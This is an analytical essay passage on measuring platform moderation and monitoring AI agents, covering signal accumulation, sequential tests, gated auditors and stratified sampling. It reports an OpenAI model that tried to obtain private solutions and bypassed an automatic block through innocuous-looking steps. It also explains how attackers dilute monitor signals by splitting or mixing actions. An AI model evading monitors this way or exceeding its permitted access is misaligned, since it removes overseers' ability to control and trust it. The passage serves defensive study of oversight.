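The Board found that the staff with final authority to remove a listed account's post had no language or regional expertise and relied on colleagues' translations. Meta has had worse gaps in language expertise. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two people reviewing Facebook posts in early 2015 spoke Burmese. Its reporters found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims in Myanmar that were still online in August 2018, a year after the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country.

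The *New York Times*, citing internal documents, reported in 2021 that 87% of the time Facebook budgeted for classifying misinformation went to the United States, although North America had about 10% of its daily users. Facebook replied that the figure left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked elsewhere.

A global average can hide a sharp rise in violations in one language. If a language accounts for 0.1% of views and the prevalence of violations in that language rises from 0.1% to 2%, the worldwide figure rises by only about 0.002 percentage points. Meta labels samples in several languages and says it is confident that they represent the world, but it also says that it enforces its rules in many more languages than it measures.

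### Comments, messages and private groups

Meta's measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, and leaves out private conversations. YouTube's rate covers views of videos, not comments. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of corrections and new rules, YouTube removed about 894 million comments in the third quarter of 2023. Most were spam, but 8.1%, about 72 million, were harassment or cyberbullying. Software first flagged 99.5% of the removed comments. Like Facebook's proactive rate, these figures don't show how many abusive comments remained.

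Only members can report posts in a private group, and they may like what they see. In 2019, ProPublica revealed that a secret Facebook group for current and former US Border Patrol agents, with about 9,500 members, contained jokes about migrants' deaths and sexual images mocking a congresswoman. The group had existed for about three years. A congressional committee later reported that the agency had found misconduct by 60 of its employees.

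### What changed in January 2025

In January 2025, Meta narrowed its automatic searches. It kept searching for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, but relied more on user reports to find less severe violations. It also required more certainty before removing a post and loosened some of its rules on hateful speech. Meta made these changes because 10–20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

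| Facebook | October–December 2024 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful items Meta acted on | 5.8 million | 3.4 million |
| Spam items Meta acted on | 730 million | 366 million |
| Prevalence of bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | about 0.09% |

The spam row exaggerates the change, because the figure for the end of 2024 was unusually high. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* gives 436 million for the first quarter of 2024, so the fall over a full year was only 16%.

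The fall in action against hateful posts is much harder to dismiss. Meta acted on 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, down 79% from 5.8 million before the change. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that when an Australian royal commissioner asked Meta's policy director, Benjamin Good, for a plausible explanation in July 2026, he said he didn't know. Fewer mistakes can't account for most of the fall. Even if 20% of the original actions had been mistakes, avoiding them all would have left about 4.6 million. The looser rules explain some of the rest, and less searching probably explains much of it. Good agreed that hateful posts might stay up because nobody reports them, but said Meta was monitoring this carefully.

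Meta says that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, but this is only partly reassuring because posts that its new rules allow no longer count as violations, however many people see them. Stricter rules can also raise the measured rate of violations. YouTube's violative view rate rose slightly in 2025 after the company tightened its rules on online gambling.

Meta estimated that it had halved its mistakes in the United States within a quarter, and by mid-2026 about 91% of its removals on Facebook worldwide were correct. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. The 91% measures only precision, so a platform could reach 100% by removing a single obviously illegal post and leaving everything else up.

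The measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook has roughly tripled since the end of 2024. Meta attributed part of the early rise to its efforts to avoid mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise largely to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta attributed the latest rise to real-world events. No one can tell how much of the tripling is real without relabelling an old sample under the new procedures.

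The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after Meta eased moderation. Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) reports a total of nearly eight million comments.

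The group used AI models to classify the comments and reported an accuracy of about 79%. If that means the models classified 79% of all comments correctly, they made well over a million errors, which could make a count of a few thousand threats unreliable. If it means that 79% of the flagged threats were real, a fourfold rise would be hard to explain by classification errors alone. The comparison also has no control group, and the months after the change were the first of a new and divisive presidency.

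Even so, Meta's reply that hateful conduct had not become more prevalent is consistent with the finding. Threats of violence fall under a separate policy, and a few thousand comments to 100 people would barely change an average over everything that Facebook's users see.

### What European rules add

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish data on their moderation and pay for an independent audit every year. The data include the number of moderators for each official EU language, which global prevalence figures don't show. In May 2024 the European Commission used such reports to question X, formerly Twitter. X had cut its moderation team by almost 20% since its previous report, and the team covered 7 of the EU's 24 official languages, down from 11.

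The auditors check whether a platform complies with the law, for example whether it gives users a workable way to report illegal content. The law doesn't require the auditors or the platform to estimate how often users see violations. *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, an online collection of Meta's data, notes that the company publishes its prevalence figures voluntarily. Meta could therefore stop publishing them.

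Checks on reporting tools matter more now that Meta does less searching for violations itself. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta made it unnecessarily hard to report illegal content. Meta has since made reporting easier for users in the EU, according to *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users* (Hutchinson, 2026). But an easier form won't help much if Meta doesn't act on the reports. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, said in April 2026 that Instagram had left up 93% of the hateful and extremist content the League's researchers reported. The League chose what to report, so some of it may have been within Instagram's rules.

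### Averages and small campaigns

Prevalence tracks large changes over time well. YouTube's rate was 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017, according to the NZ Herald, and a fall from there to 0.18% is far too large to be sampling error. Counts of removals, like counts of customs seizures, could not have shown the fall.

Random sampling can easily miss a small coordinated campaign. Suppose a campaign gets 500,000 views on a day when people view posts 100 billion times. A random sample of 10,000 views has about a 5% chance of including any from the campaign, and a reviewer who drew one would see a single post that might break no rule by itself. Knowing how common fake accounts are doesn't help much either, because it doesn't show which of them work together. Meta (2026), for example, estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily users at the end of 2025.

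Meta finds these campaigns through separate investigations. In late 2025 it removed an Iranian network in which some accounts posed as political scientists and others spread what they wrote. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes another operation, which bought many ads aimed at France and Germany and expanded to Hungary before an election there. Meta also publishes technical traces of such operations so researchers elsewhere can look for connected accounts.

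## What if the harm is spread over many harmless-looking actions?

A review of every social media post can miss a coordinated campaign if no post breaks a rule by itself, and a review of every action by an AI agent can miss harm in the same way. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a folder to prepare a report. An hour later it moves the folder to a shared drive, and the next day it gives an outside contractor access to that drive. Reviewers who see each action alone could reasonably approve all three, but the three actions together give the contractor access to the customer list.

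When harm is spread over many harmless-looking actions, the sensitivity s in the detection formula, 1 − (1 − ps)^k, is close to zero. Raising the sampling rate p to 100% barely helps, because reviewers then read every malign action but recognise almost none of them.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had built to work alone for very long periods and was using internally on a limited scale. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it.

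On one task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to obtain them. An automatic check blocked the attempt, but the model then bypassed the block through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI concluded that monitoring single actions is no longer enough for models that work for hours, days or weeks, and that monitors also need to assess what outcome the actions are leading to.

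However, the model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was trying to get round the check. A reviewer who read those comments could probably have recognised the problem without seeing the whole sequence. A model that did not write down its purpose would be much harder to catch.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

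To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that all the actions they missed were of low severity. It then restored limited access, and after several weeks had seen no serious circumvention.

Success on replayed incidents is only weak evidence about new ones, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. In at least one miss, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, and this was harmless partly because the command happened to time out.

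### How weak signals add up

A trajectory monitor can still miss harm that someone spreads over several sessions or accounts. To find it, an organisation has to add up weak evidence from many actions.

Suppose a monitor gives every action a suspicion score. Harmless actions score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and malign ones score 0.1 on average with the same spread. A single score is then almost useless for telling them apart. If the organisation flags every score above 4, it flags about 3 in 100,000 harmless actions and 5 in 100,000 malign ones.

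The total is more informative. Over n malign actions by one actor, the expected total is 0.1n. The standard deviation of the total is only √n, because high and low scores partly cancel out. The signal, measured in standard deviations, is therefore:

0.1n / √n = 0.1√n

The signal averages 1 after 100 malign actions and 4 after 1,600. Because of random variation, the signal from an actor with 1,600 malign actions exceeds 4 only half the time. A 95% chance of exceeding 4 requires about 3,200 malign actions.

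The threshold is as high as 4 because the organisation has many actors to check. Among 5,000 harmless accounts, about 114 would exceed 2 by chance, but usually none would exceed 4.

An attacker can weaken the signal by using several accounts. If 16 accounts split the 1,600 actions evenly, each takes 100 and shows a signal of only 1. About 800 of 5,000 harmless accounts would score at least that high by chance. If the organisation can link the 16 accounts, the combined signal is 4 again. Adding up the scores of all accounts instead would give a signal of just 0.16, because the 1,600 malign actions are a small part of the running example's 1,010,000.

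Mixing malign actions with ordinary work also weakens the signal, and an intruder in a busy employee's account does this without extra effort. If one in ten of an account's actions is malign, 1,600 malign actions come with 14,400 harmless ones, and the signal falls to about 1.3.

Sampling makes detection even harder. If the monitor scores a random 1% of actions, it scores only about 16 of the 1,600, and the signal is 0.4. Adding up evidence therefore works better with a monitor cheap enough to run on every action than with thorough reviews of a small sample.

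These calculations assume that the scores vary independently. If every pair of scores from the same account had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the total would rise from 40 to about 165, and the signal would drop from 4 standard deviations to just under 1. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) criticises a related mistake in tests of AI agents, where researchers run models several times on a handful of tasks and treat every run as independent.

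A steady bias causes false alarms instead. An agent that maintains firewalls may score 0.1 above average on harmless work, and after 1,600 actions its total will look just like the attacker's. Comparing it with other agents that do the same job would help, if there are enough of them.

### Tests that update after every action

The organisation can assess an actor after each action instead of waiting for a fixed number. One method is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The organisation keeps a running ratio for each actor and, after every action, multiplies it by how much more likely the new score would be from a malign actor than from a harmless one. It raises an alarm if the ratio passes an upper limit, clears the actor if the ratio falls below a lower one, and otherwise waits for the next action.

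Wald proved that this test needs the fewest observations on average for a given accuracy. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) explains that the proof assumes the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. With the 0.1 shift, a 95% chance of detection and the same false alarm rate as before, the test would need about 1,900 malign actions on average, compared with 3,200 for a fixed sample. It would clear a harmless actor after about 600 actions. But an actor that has passed the test can still turn malign, or an attacker can take over its account.

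The *cumulative sum test*, which E. S. Page published in 1954, looks for such a change. *SafeDream* (2026) uses it on conversations in which someone tries to lead a chatbot into a harmful answer over many turns. After each turn t, the system takes a risk score Λ_t, subtracts a baseline κ and adds the result to a running total G:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + Λ_t − κ)

It raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. Since G can't fall below zero, a long record of good behaviour can't offset an actor's later bad behaviour.

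*SafeDream* sets κ to the average score in harmless conversations. That would be too low over thousands of agent actions, because random variation alone would eventually push G past any threshold. A common solution is to set κ halfway between the harmless and malign averages, which is 0.05 in the example. G then tends to fall during harmless work, but it also tends to fall during an attack if fewer than half of the account's actions are malign.

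For a given false alarm rate, the cumulative sum test has the shortest worst-case delay in detecting a change. This result again assumes that scores are independent, and that the organisation knows how they behave before and after the change. An attacker who varies the pace of the attack can violate both assumptions. *Amplify, Don't Create* applies the test to slow-acting prompt injections, and acknowledges that its monitor has no calibrated false alarm rate.

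An evaluator can limit false alarms without assuming that the outcomes of tasks are independent. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), the evaluator sets a reference rate of unsafe events that a harmless agent should not exceed on any task, whatever happened before. A measure of evidence starts at 1, rises with each unsafe event and falls with each safe task. If it reaches 20, the agent loses permission to continue. A harmless agent has at most a 5% chance of being stopped this way, but so does an attacker who keeps unsafe events at or below the reference rate.

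*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses a similar measure to check whether a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are leaking out through its responses. The researchers first measure how often harmless responses contain certain irregularities. Evidence of a leak then builds up if later responses contain them more often. The guarantee against false alarms holds on average over prompts like those in the harmless sample, so it could fail if ordinary users started asking for different things.

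### Waiting for the next alert

Security staff who get an alert about one user can act at once or wait to see whether more follow. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2008) works out how long they should wait, given that most alerts are false.

The pattern of alerts matters. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an intruder, and the detector raises an alert in 20% of intruders' sessions and 1% of other people's. One alert raises the probability that a user is an intruder from 0.1% to 2%. Alerts in the next two sessions would raise it to 29% and then 89%. Sessions without an alert lower it, so three alerts in a year mean very little for someone who logs in every day, because an innocent user would get three or four by chance.

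A simple "m-strike" policy acts against a user after a set number of alerts. If the count never expired, a three-strike policy in this example would eventually act against almost every long-standing user. Ögüt and colleagues derived an optimal policy, but it is hard to use, so they also developed a simpler, short-sighted one. In their simulations, the simpler policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than m-strike policies.

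*The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) considers the detector's settings together with the waiting time. The two affect each other because a team willing to wait for a third alert can tolerate a more sensitive detector.

Waiting also gives a real intruder more time. Waiting makes sense when the damage builds up gradually, but not when the next action could delete the company's records. The counters on small European card payments work without anyone having to decide whether activity is suspicious.

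### Where to check a chain of agents

Harm can also build up as work passes between agents, when one agent's false result becomes the next one's starting point. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies where to place a limited number of checks in such a chain.

Their system records which outputs depend on which. At each chosen point, an AI auditor reads the work that led to that point since the last check. If the auditor finds a problem, the system blocks the affected work and redoes it.

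To choose the points, the system gives each output a weight, which is the number of rounds since its agent was last checked multiplied by the number of outputs it could affect, including itself. For example, if an agent was last checked three rounds ago and four other outputs depend on its output, that output gets a weight of 3 × 5 = 15. The system then repeatedly picks the point that would remove the most unchecked weight from the chain.

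In each experiment, the researchers made 20% of the agents malicious and told them to insert false claims or corrupted results. On a set of coordination tasks, this cut the average score from 0.82 to 0.44, and BRA-Audit brought it back to 0.82. Two more intensive methods reached 0.84 and 0.87. BRA-Audit processed 17% and 28% less text than those methods, but still about twice as much as the same agents processed without an attack or an audit.

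The researchers also varied the share of candidate points they checked, on 150 reasoning questions and a set of tasks in which agents develop research ideas:

| Points checked | Reasoning score under attack | Research score under attack | Harmless runs wrongly flagged (reasoning / research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0% / 0% |
| 40%, at random | 0.82 | 0.82 | not reported |
| 40%, chosen by BRA-Audit | 0.86 | 0.90 | 5% / 6% |
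| 100% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 12% / 16% |

Choosing the points carefully did better than choosing them at random, for about the same cost. Checking every point instead of 40% of them slightly improved the reasoning score, did not improve the research score, and more than doubled the false alarms.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to rare, deliberate attacks. A fifth of the agents were malicious, whereas only one action in 50,000 is malign in the running example. The scores measure how well the agents did a benchmark task, not how much harm they caused. The malicious agents also didn't time their actions to avoid the checks. An agent that could predict the schedule might wait until just after an audit to act.

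### Why linking actions needs stored records

A cumulative sum test stores only one number per account, but the organisation has to decide beforehand what to score. A monitor usually needs records of earlier actions to recognise that three ordinary steps add up to a data leak, or that 16 accounts belong to one attacker.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of prompts and responses for its most capable models because, it said, some misuse can't be detected from a single request. The rule mainly affected business customers who previously had "zero data retention", under which the company kept neither. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work, and says that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests.

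According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or access key against that same customer, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

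A monitor with a 30-day window can still add up only 30 days of actions. In the earlier example, an attacker would have to take about 53 malign actions a day to reach a signal of 4 within that window. At 20 a day, the signal would never get much above 2.4, even if the attacker stayed hidden for more than a year, as some of the network intruders described earlier did.

### The privacy objection

Stored prompts can contain medical records, legal advice and unpublished business plans. Anthropic says its staff can't read them by default, that only a small group may review flagged content, and that a tamper-proof log records every access. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems flag it or the law requires otherwise. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to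 two years.

Microsoft temporarily stopped its employees from using Claude Fable 5, the first widely available model under the rule, because it was concerned that staff might enter customer data or company information that a rival could then see during an investigation. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers were reviewing the policy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many banks, law firms and health companies have strict rules about who may see some of their information, so any human reviewer would have to be one of their own employees.

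AI companies have since tried to monitor data without possessing it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system in which automated monitors search for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected problem but does not see the content.

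Anthropic announced a similar option in September 2026 and opened it for public testing in November. Customers can store the records themselves, and Anthropic's automated systems send any warnings to the customer's security team. The 30-day rule remains the default for other customers, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, although some eligible companies can temporarily use the models with zero retention.

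These systems largely resolve the objection that another company's employees might read confidential material. But customers then have to investigate the warnings themselves, which is a weakness if the culprit works on the security team. Keeping each customer's records separate could also hide a wider attack. If someone spreads 1,600 malign actions evenly over stolen accounts at 16 companies, each company's records show a signal of only 1. An AI provider could count the warnings across customers, but a signal of 1 is too weak to trigger one.

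## When does risk-weighted review beat random sampling?

Reviewers catch more malign actions if they know which streams have the highest rate of them and concentrate there. Suppose 10 of the 20 malign actions in the running example are high-impact and 10 are routine. Under the even plan, which samples both streams at about 1%, reviewers read one malign action every five days on average. If they instead assign 9,000 of their 10,000 daily reviews to high-impact actions and 1,000 to routine ones, they read nine a day.

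This weighted plan is a form of *stratified sampling*. The organisation sorts items into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each at a rate it chooses for that group. Here the rates are 90% for high-impact actions and 0.1% for routine ones.

The weighted plan would still catch more malign actions than the even one if far fewer of them were high-impact. High-impact actions make up about 1% of all actions, so the weighted plan does better whenever they include more than about 1% of the malign ones. But if all 20 malign actions were routine, reviewers would read one every 50 days under the weighted plan, compared with one every five days under the even plan.

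### Estimating totals from unequal samples

Over 100 days of the weighted plan, reviewers would read an average of 900 malign high-impact actions and one malign routine action. The routine stream contains half of the malign actions, but these raw counts would make it look almost free of them.

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard correction in 1952. Each find counts as one divided by its chance of selection, p:

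estimated total = sum of 1/p over all finds

The high-impact finds give an estimate of 900/0.9 = 1,000 malign actions, and the routine find gives 1/0.001 = 1,000. The total is 2,000 in 100 days, or the correct rate of 20 a day. The method works because each malign routine action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting as 1,000 and otherwise counts as zero, so on average it counts as one.

The estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one period. About 37% of 100-day periods would contain no routine find, and in those the estimate would be about 10 malign actions a day. Another 18% would contain two, and the estimate would be about 30.

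The correction fails for actions that have no chance of selection. If the organisation used all 10,000 reviews on high-impact actions, it would find 10 malign actions a day but no malign routine ones to weight, so its estimate would stay at 10 a day however long the reviews went on. TD Bank's unmonitored transfers had this problem, as do unlogged agent actions. The correction also fails for haphazard samples, where nobody knows the chances of selection.

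### Border testing in Greece

In the summer of 2020, Greece had too few COVID-19 tests for all its arriving travellers, so it used a system called Eva to decide whom to test at all 40 points of entry. In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (*Nature*, 2021), Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe how they built Eva and how well it worked.

Every household filled in a form at least a day before arrival. Eva grouped travellers into types, in practice by country and sometimes region, and estimated each type's infection rate from the previous two weeks of test results. It then gave most tests to the types with the highest estimated rates, and some to those whose rates were still very uncertain. The researchers warned that without these exploratory tests, Eva would within days have had no recent data on many types, leaving a "blind spot" if infections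 among them suddenly rose.

In August and September, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have. In October the ratio fell to 1.36. Fewer people were travelling by then, so the share Greece tested had risen from about 18% to 31%. Targeting matters less as that share grows, and would make no difference if everyone were tested.

Eva also did better than targeting based on public statistics. Testing travellers in proportion to their home country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests would have found 69% to 80% as many infections as Eva did in the peak season. These statistics were hardly better than guessing at predicting which countries' travellers had an infection rate above 0.5%. A company that assumes certain agent actions are dangerous could be making a similar mistake, and it would need to review other actions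 to find out.

The researchers estimated what random testing would have found by reweighting Eva's results, using the same principle as the Horvitz-Thompson correction, rather than by running a trial. About 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, roughly 100 times the base rate in the running example, so Eva had many more cases to learn from. Most infected travellers without symptoms presumably didn't know they were infected, so they had no reason to change their route to avoid a test, as an attacker might.

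### Choosing which agent tests to run

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) applied a similar idea to testing an AI agent. It used 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios in which the agent handles airline bookings. Each scenario had a fixed impact score, from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (an action the agent could not undo). The aim was to maximize the total impact of the failures found in a limited number of trials.

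Their best method for small budgets, a version of *Thompson sampling*, keeps a range of plausible failure rates for every scenario. Before each trial, it draws one rate at random from each range, multiplies it by that scenario's impact score and runs the scenario with the highest result. A scenario with few trials has a wide range, so the method sometimes draws a high rate for it and tests it again. The method also uses features known in advance, such as whether a task involves a payment, to predict how often untested scenarios will fail.

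With 50 trials, this method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed tester could have found, while spreading the trials evenly found 25%. It used 3% of its trials on scenarios that never failed, while the even spread used 34%. A simpler rule found 82% of the impact-weighted failures. Nine times in ten it picked the scenario with the highest impact score multiplied by its observed failure rate, and otherwise it picked at random. With 700 trials, which covered nearly the whole collection, all the adaptive methods found almost everything and the even spread found 81%.

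These results come from replaying one set of recordings for one airline benchmark. More importantly, about two in five of the evenly spread trials failed, so the method got useful feedback almost at once. In the running example, however, random reviews reveal so few malign actions that the method would have very little to learn from.

The score also counts every failure, even if the same scenario fails in the same way each time. An organisation looking for unknown problems would value the tenth identical failure much less than the first. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury caution that a scenario with few trials is unexamined, not "verified safe".

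### When scores learn only from past catches

Suppose two streams are the same size and 0.1% of the actions in each are malign. Reviewers read 9,000 actions from stream A and 1,000 from stream B, and find nine malign actions in A and one in B. If the organisation divides next month's reviews in proportion to the number of malign actions found in each stream, reviewers will read the same numbers from A and B again. The results will seem to confirm that A is nine times as dangerous.

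Dividing finds by the number of reviews would reveal the mistake, since both streams have one find per 1,000 reviews. But that is impossible for a stream with no reviews. The mistake can also be harder to see if an AI model produces the risk scores. If its training data label every unreviewed action as harmless, the model will learn to treat the typical features of neglected streams as signs of safety.

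The IRS, the US tax authority, has long used random audits to avoid this problem. It gives each individual tax return a risk score based on results from its National Research Program, which audits a random sample of returns from groups defined by income and other characteristics. The IRS audits far more returns because they look suspicious, but the results of those audits don't feed into the score. The random audits therefore help the IRS choose which returns to target, as well as estimate unpaid tax.

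Some evidence suggests that this works. In 2006, the IRS introduced formulas based on the program's newer data, and TIGTA (2009), the inspector general that oversees the agency, found that audits of the returns these formulas selected were becoming more productive overall. But audits by one group of examiners had generally been more productive in several of the years just before the change. The inspector general suggested that staff might be screening the selected returns poorly.

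Random audits are expensive and burden honest taxpayers, so the IRS has cut them back. According to GAO, the sample fell from about 45,000 returns for the 2001 tax year to about 4,000 in recent years. The IRS now uses AI to choose the returns. For 1,500 of them, every return filed has some chance of selection, but the selection favors returns that might reveal new kinds of misreporting. The other 2,500 are returns where the IRS expects an audit to change the tax bill substantially. The smaller sample has made some estimates less certain. For example, the program used to audit more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed a tax credit for low-income workers, and now audits fewer than 500.

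The IRS has also developed AI models that look for unusual combinations of entries in current tax returns without training on past audits. Such models avoid inheriting the biases of earlier selection, but they also get no feedback on whether the unusual returns were wrong. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) concluded that the IRS could not readily show whether the models had improved its audits. In a pilot, one model would have raised more tax per hour of audit work, but more audits would have ended with no change to the return.

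The supply of audit results is also shrinking. GAO's 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* describes IRS officials' concern that staff cuts will reduce the number of audits, leaving too little data to retrain the models when new tax laws change how people behave.

Issues that examiners miss can also distort the scores. In an IRS pilot, two groups of examiners independently reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million, and generally identified different issues. A score trained on only one group's results would count whatever that group missed as honest reporting.

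### Combining targeting with estimation

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate the total. They used results from the random audits of 2006 to 2014 as a miniature population of taxpayers. In each simulated year, a program chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit and received the results a year later.

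One program always picked the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. Another picked 90% of its audits this way and the rest at random. Both used the prediction model to estimate unpaid tax across the whole population. The researchers' own method, *adaptive bin sampling*, sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment, picks from the riskier groups more often, and chooses at random within each group. Every return then has a known chance of selection, so the researchers could use the Horvitz-Thompson correction.

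| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Typical variation of the estimate | Audits finding less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Highest predictions, plus 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

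Always auditing the cases with the highest predicted unpaid tax found over three times as much unpaid tax as random auditing. Its estimates varied little but were consistently wrong, so anyone who judged them only by how closely they agreed would have trusted them too much. Making a tenth of the audits random cut the average error by more than half.

Adaptive bin sampling found nearly as much tax and removed almost all of the average error, but its individual estimates varied about twice as much as those from random auditing. The researchers could reduce this variation by giving every group a minimum chance of selection. One version reduced it from 31% to 24.5% but found $1 million less tax.

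These results also cast doubt on whether random checks soon improve targeting enough to justify doing them. The program with no deliberate random audits after its first two years found the most tax, although the differences between the three targeted methods were within the margin of error. Henderson and colleagues suggest that tax returns are so varied and hard to predict that the program explored by accident, and warn that this might not happen in a larger population. It seems even less likely when the behavior being looked for is rare. Nearly half of the random audits in this data found at least $200 of unpaid tax, whereas only one action in 50,000 is malign in the running example.

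### A gate in front of an AI auditor

A gate is an extreme form of risk weighting, because the actions it skips have no chance of review. In October 2026, three researchers at Purdue University measured this drawback in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*. They replayed recordings of AI agents doing office tasks, some of which ended in harm, and compared auditing every action with auditing only those that triggered a rule.

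Some of the gate's rules looked at a single action and others at a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and later sending data out. The gate began with one broad rule, which selected every action that could change something or send information out. Over five rounds, an AI model then rewrote both the rules and the auditor's instructions. The researchers kept a new version only if it improved this score:

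J = sensitivity − false positive rate − 0.1 × (audit cost / audit cost of the first version)

They then tested the result on 149 runs, 81 unsafe and 68 safe, of tasks not used in the tuning. A run counted as detected if the auditor judged one action malicious or three suspicious.

| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action audited | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
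| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

With the tuned gate, the auditor made 71% fewer checks and detected 59 unsafe runs instead of 66. If it had used this smaller number of checks to review every action in randomly selected runs, it would have detected only about 19 unsafe runs.

Auditing every action caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned system missed, while the tuned system caught three that the full audit missed. In five of the ten, the gate skipped the action that had shown the full audit that the run was unsafe. In the other five, the auditor read the relevant actions but judged them too mildly or found too few of them suspicious. Better gate rules could therefore have caught at most five of these ten runs.

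A rule can sound sensible and still perform poorly. Before tuning, the broad starting rule saved less than a fifth of the audits, and the system detected fewer than half as many unsafe runs as the full audit. Because the tuning changed both the auditor's instructions and the gate, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

The company that provided the auditing model sometimes refused to process a record because of its harmful content, and the researchers made the unusual choice to count each refusal as a detection. Refusals accounted for 14 of the tuned system's 59 detections. Without them, its detection rate would have been at least 55.6%, and the full audit's at least 64.2%. Counting refusals is reasonable in practice, since only one of the 15 runs with a refusal was safe, but the resulting rates reflect the provider's filter as well as the auditor.

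The false positive rate is also uncertain. On a separate set of 74 runs, tuning raised it from 12.1% to 24.2%, even though most of the tasks in that set had also appeared in the tuning data. If every trajectory in the running example had 200 actions, a rate of 5.9% would produce about 300 false alarms a day, and a rate of 24.2% would produce about 1,200.

The researchers also staged attacks on two small systems of cooperating agents. The auditor detected all 20 attacks and flagged none of the 20 harmless runs, with or without the gate, and the gate reduced the text the auditor processed by more than 80%. But the harmless runs included few legitimate actions that looked dangerous, and the attackers didn't try to get past the gate.

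An organisation could measure what such a gate misses by also auditing a random share of the actions it skips. In the main test, the gate avoided roughly 870 audits. Auditing a tenth of the skipped actions would have added about 87 audits to the tuned system's 347, with a 10% chance of picking any particular action that revealed an attack. This would catch few of the missed runs, but over many more runs it would show how often the gate was wrong.

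### What 1,000 random reviews can reveal

The 1,000 routine reviews in the weighted plan serve a similar purpose. They catch one malign action every 100 days, whereas moving them to the high-impact stream would catch one more every day. But they could reveal a big rise in malign routine actions that the organisation would otherwise never notice.

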